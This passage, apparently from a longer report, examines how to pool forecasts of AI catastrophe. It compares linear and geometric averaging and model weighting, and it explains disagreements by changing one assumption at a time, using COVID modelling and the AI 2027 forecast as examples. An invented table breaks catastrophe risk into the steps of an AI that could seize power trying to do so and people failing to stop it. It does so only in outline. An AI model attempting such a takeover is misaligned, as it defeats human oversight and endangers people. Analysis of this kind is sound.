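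Epoch AI warned that its combined model forecast depended on the weights and even more on the averaging method, but the weights matter more for the probability by 2050. Pooling the five models' odds with the team's weights gives 24% instead of 29%, a much smaller change than the 25-point gap between the highest and lowest staff weightings. The forecast date is more sensitive because the team's combined probability rose slowly, from 27% in 2050 to 54% in 2100. At about half a point a year, a five-point change could move the median date by roughly a decade.

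### When each rule makes sense

Epoch AI chose linear pooling for the models because each starts from different assumptions. If exactly one set of assumptions is right, the probability of the event is the average of the models' probabilities, weighted by the chance that each model's assumptions are right. Linear pooling computes this average. The argument doesn't fit the five models perfectly, since several could be partly right at once. The brain simulation model also doesn't forecast transformative AI directly, because AI could arrive by another route first. The review suggests treating its date as an upper limit if other approaches fail or progress very slowly.

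*Average probabilities, not log odds*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives two more arguments for linear pooling. First, decisions depend on probabilities, so if one expert puts a serious danger at 1% and another at 0.01%, checking whether the first is right matters more than checking whether the second should have said 0.0001%. Second, in a large group, one unreliable person can shift an average of probabilities only slightly, but can shift an average of log odds as far as they like.

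Geometric pooling can also produce probabilities that don't sum to 100%. In the essay's example, exactly one of three events must happen, and each of three experts gives a different event 50% and the other two 25%. By symmetry, each event should get a third, but pooling the odds separately for each event gives each about 32.5%, for a total of about 97%. Rescaling the probabilities corrects the total, but then each event's probability depends on which other events the experts were asked about.

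Elkin and Pettigrew (2024), in *Opinion Pooling*, use forecasts of heavy rain, light rain and no rain to show a related problem that would affect AI risk in the same way. Suppose two people both put the chance of AI catastrophe at 10%, but one divides it into 8% for misuse and 2% for loss of control, and the other does the reverse. Pooling their answers geometrically over three outcomes (misuse, loss of control and no catastrophe) and rescaling to 100% gives misuse and loss of control about 4.1% each. The total risk is then about 8.2%, although both people said 10%. Linear pooling gives 10% however finely one divides the outcomes.

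The main theoretical argument for geometric pooling is that it gives the same result whether people average their estimates before or after updating on new evidence. Suppose testers find something that everybody agrees is ten times as likely if AI will cause a catastrophe as if it won't. The concerned group should raise its estimate from 20% to 71%, and the sceptics theirs from 0.12% to 1.2%. The linear average of the new estimates is 36%, but averaging the old estimates first and then applying the evidence gives 53%. Geometric pooling gives about 15% in either order.

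Elkin and Pettigrew don't think this counts heavily against linear pooling, because the weights should change when evidence arrives. If the concerned group thought the finding more likely than the sceptics did, it made the better prediction and deserves more weight. Suppose the finding had a 50% chance of turning up if a catastrophe is coming and a 5% chance otherwise. The concerned group would have given the finding a 14% probability, and the sceptics about 5%. Dividing the weights in that proportion gives the concerned group 73% of the weight, and the linear average of the updated estimates becomes 53%, the same as if the estimates were averaged first and then updated.

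They also show that no rule that produces a single pooled probability has all the properties they consider desirable. If such a rule keeps any probability everyone agrees on, and bases the pooled probability of an event only on the probabilities people gave that event, it has to be linear pooling. But linear pooling with fixed weights always gives the same answer whether people update on new evidence before or after pooling only if one person has all the weight. Of the rules they examine, only one has every property on their list, and it produces a set of probabilities instead of a single number.

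The case for geometric pooling is stronger when estimates near 0 or 1 reflect better information. A reader of the LessWrong essay gave the example of ten people estimating the chance of winning a lottery, where nine say one in 100 million and the tenth says one in ten. Linear pooling gives about 1%, which would make a cheap ticket look like a bargain, while geometric pooling gives about one in 20 million. Other readers reported that averages of log odds had beaten averages of probabilities on single yes-or-no questions on Metaculus. One of them simulated experts who follow the same stream of news but stop at different times. The experts with the most extreme forecasts had usually seen the most news, and averaging log odds worked better.

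The sceptics' 0.12% doesn't clearly come from better information of this kind, since both groups had spent weeks debating the same arguments. The two groups' estimates look more like the results of rival models, at most one of which can be about right. That favours linear pooling. But the pooled estimate of 10% is little more than half of the concerned group's estimate, and the weight of one half is a guess about which group to trust.

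Sometimes no average is right. Suppose two experts start at 50%, collect independent evidence and each arrive at 25%. Each has found evidence that favours "no" by three to one, so their combined evidence favours it by nine to one and the probability should be 10%. If they had each started at 10% and risen to 25%, the combined probability should be 50%. Both rules give 25% in both cases. Someone who pools published p(doom)s rarely knows where people started or how much of their evidence overlaps, so correcting for this would add another guess.

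### Averaging risk models without a track record

Explicit risk models may be no easier to average than opinions, even though their assumptions are written down, because they can be built for different purposes. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues reported in September 2026 increasingly agreed that the field should expect to need several risk models. One reason is that a model designed to show whether a risk has crossed a threshold may be a poor guide to which safeguard works best. Cautious assumptions that give an upper limit are safer for checking a threshold, while a rough lower limit may be enough for comparing safeguards.

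The other reason is uncertainty about how to build the models. Jackson and colleagues say that climate science and epidemiology handle this with Bayesian model averaging, using weights based on the probability that each model has predictive skill. For the method, they cite a general statistics tutorial and a 2005 study by Raftery and others on forecasting surface temperatures, which is about weather, not climate projections. Climate scientists can't check their projections within days, as weather forecasters can, and the IPCC's 2021 report weighted its models equally for most quantities.

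Bayesian weights depend on how probable each model made the observed data, but there are no past AI catastrophes to test the models against, as Jackson and colleagues point out. Waiting would help very little. Suppose one model puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% a year and another at 0.01%, and both start with half the weight. The probability of ten years without a catastrophe is 90.4% under the first model and 99.9% under the second. If those ten years pass without one, the second model's weight rises only from 50% to 52.5%. Until researchers have a better test, anyone who averages such models has to use equal weights or, like Epoch AI's staff, weights based on personal trust.

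Ransomware causes losses every year, which could be used to tell good models from bad ones much sooner. But workshop participants noted that estimates of the damage vary a lot between sources. They also expected that as AI becomes part of ordinary attacks, it will become harder to measure what attackers could do without it. The paper recommends an ensemble of models, but how to average their results is still unsettled, and the paper lists methods for combining them among its research priorities.

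### Showing the results side by side

Researchers can learn from the models without merging them. They can publish each result separately, as those who read model results as possibilities would prefer, and look for the reasons the results differ.

In *Multiple models for outbreak decision support in the face of uncertainty*, Shea, Borchering and colleagues (2023) asked 16 teams with 17 COVID-19 models what would happen in an American county of 100,000 people under four plans for reopening workplaces, from opening immediately to staying closed for six months. After a first round, every team saw all the results without names, so that nobody would defer to a famous group. The teams then discussed the differences and ran their models again.

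Some of the disagreement came from differing definitions. For the plan that kept workplaces closed throughout, the teams reported very different numbers of closed days because some counted from the start of the forecast and others from an earlier stay-at-home order. In the second round they all agreed. If Shea and colleagues had averaged the first results, they would have presented a misunderstanding as uncertainty about the epidemic. People who estimate AI risk use "catastrophe" in at least as many ways, so they should have a similar discussion before their estimates are averaged.

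Shea and colleagues eventually pooled the models linearly, with equal weights. Most individual models showed less than half as much uncertainty as the pooled result. The pooled forecast for the closed plan had a median of 73 deaths and a 50% interval of 12 to 228. In 84 similar counties that actually stayed closed, the median was 48 reported deaths, and the middle half of counties reported between 27 and 71. AI researchers have no comparable set of outcomes to check their forecasts against, which is a reason to report each model's result alongside any average.

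### Finding the assumption behind a gap

If two models are explicit enough, researchers can change one assumption at a time and see how much of the gap between their forecasts disappears. The AI Futures Project did this when it replaced the forecasting model behind *AI 2027*. With median settings, the old model predicted that an AI system would first outperform the best human programmers in January 2027, and the new one predicted December 2031.

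| Change in the model | Effect on the date |
|---|---|
| Smaller speed-up of AI research from AI itself | About 2 years later |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | About 1 year later |
| Including the computing power that experiments need | About 1 year later |
| Updated estimates of other inputs | About 1 year later |

Part of the first change corrected mistakes in the old model, which contained an unintended assumption that software research doesn't get harder as it advances and a bug in how it calculated the speed-up. Averaging the two dates gives the middle of 2029, but this average makes no sense because it gives half the weight to a model with a known bug.

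The same method works for probabilities. The table gives an invented breakdown of the estimates of 20% and 0.12%.

| Step, given the earlier ones | Concerned group | Sceptics | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| People build AI that could take power | 80% | 80% | 1 |
| It tries to | 50% | 5% | 10 |
| People fail to stop it | 50% | 3% | 17 |
| Catastrophe | 20% | 0.12% | 167 |

The sceptics' estimate would rise to 2% if they adopted the concerned group's figure for the last step, or to 1.2% if they adopted its figure for the middle step instead. More research on when such AI will arrive would not change the gap between the two groups' estimates. Readers cannot work out any of this from the pooled figures of 10% and 1.7%.

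Most people who state a p(doom) don't publish such a breakdown, but researchers can try to reconstruct one from what they say. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used several language models to extract arguments about AI from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. They sorted the premises into current facts, forecasts, causes, definitions and values. On existential risk, they found 87 optimistic conclusions and 106 pessimistic ones. They judged 82% of 9,182 pairs from different speakers to be contradictory.

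The two sides differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about cause and effect, and rarely disagreed about current facts. LeCun and Yampolskiy, whose estimates of the chance of doom are at opposite ends of the published range, both treat human extinction as unacceptable and agree on what AI can do now. They disagree about how fast its abilities will grow and whether people could recover from a failure. LeCun argues that countermeasures have always followed new technologies, while Yampolskiy argues that a single failure could be final.

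These reconstructions are partly guesswork, because the language models had to supply at least one unstated premise for 76% of all the conclusions in the study. Two people checked the arguments extracted for 30 speakers, but the speakers themselves might not accept every premise attributed to them. The method can identify a step to investigate, but not the probability that either speaker assigns to it.

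### Agreeing on what works best

A government may not need to know which model is right if the same action does best in every model. In Shea and colleagues' study, the predicted numbers of infections varied widely, but the models mostly ranked the four plans in the same order. Staying closed was best for health and opening immediately was worst. *Vote-processing rules for combining control recommendations from multiple models* describes a similar result for Ebola, where predictions of the epidemic's size varied greatly but the models largely agreed on how the possible responses compared.

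Shea and colleagues hadn't expected the rankings to be so consistent. Their plans mostly differed in how long workplaces stayed closed, and in almost any model of an infectious disease, less contact means fewer infections. But responses to AI risk differ far more in kind. Someone who fears misuse may prioritize restrictions on who can use a system, while someone who fears loss of control may prefer research on keeping AI systems correctable. Rankings also depend on the goal. When Shea and colleagues ranked the plans by days of closure instead of health, the order reversed.

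Risk models can rank measures identically and still imply different budgets. Suppose one model puts the annual loss from AI-assisted cyberattacks at $100 million and another at $10 billion. In both, measure A would prevent 40% of the loss, B 25% and C 10%, so the ranking is the same. The table shows the annual loss each measure prevents minus its annual cost.

| Measure | Annual cost | Net benefit if the loss is $100 million | Net benefit if the loss is $10 billion |
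|---|---|---|---|
| A | $60 million | –$20 million | $3.94 billion |
| B | $20 million | $5 million | $2.48 billion |
| C | $2 million | $8 million | $998 million |

If the three measures cost the same and the government could afford only one, the ranking would be enough to choose among them. But it wouldn't be enough to decide whether A is worth buying at all, because A is worth at most $40 million a year in the first model and $4 billion in the second. If the costs differ, the order also depends on the size of the loss, so C is the best buy in the first model and A is the best buy in the second.

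When the models rank the measures differently, a government could choose the measure that most models rank first, but this ignores how much the measures differ. Suppose that under two models, measure A would prevent $11 million of losses and measure B $10 million, while under a third, A would prevent $10 million and B $1 billion. The government would choose A, which would prevent $1 million more than B if either of the first two models is right, but $990 million less if the third is right. To take those amounts into account, the government would have to decide how probable each model is, which means choosing weights again.
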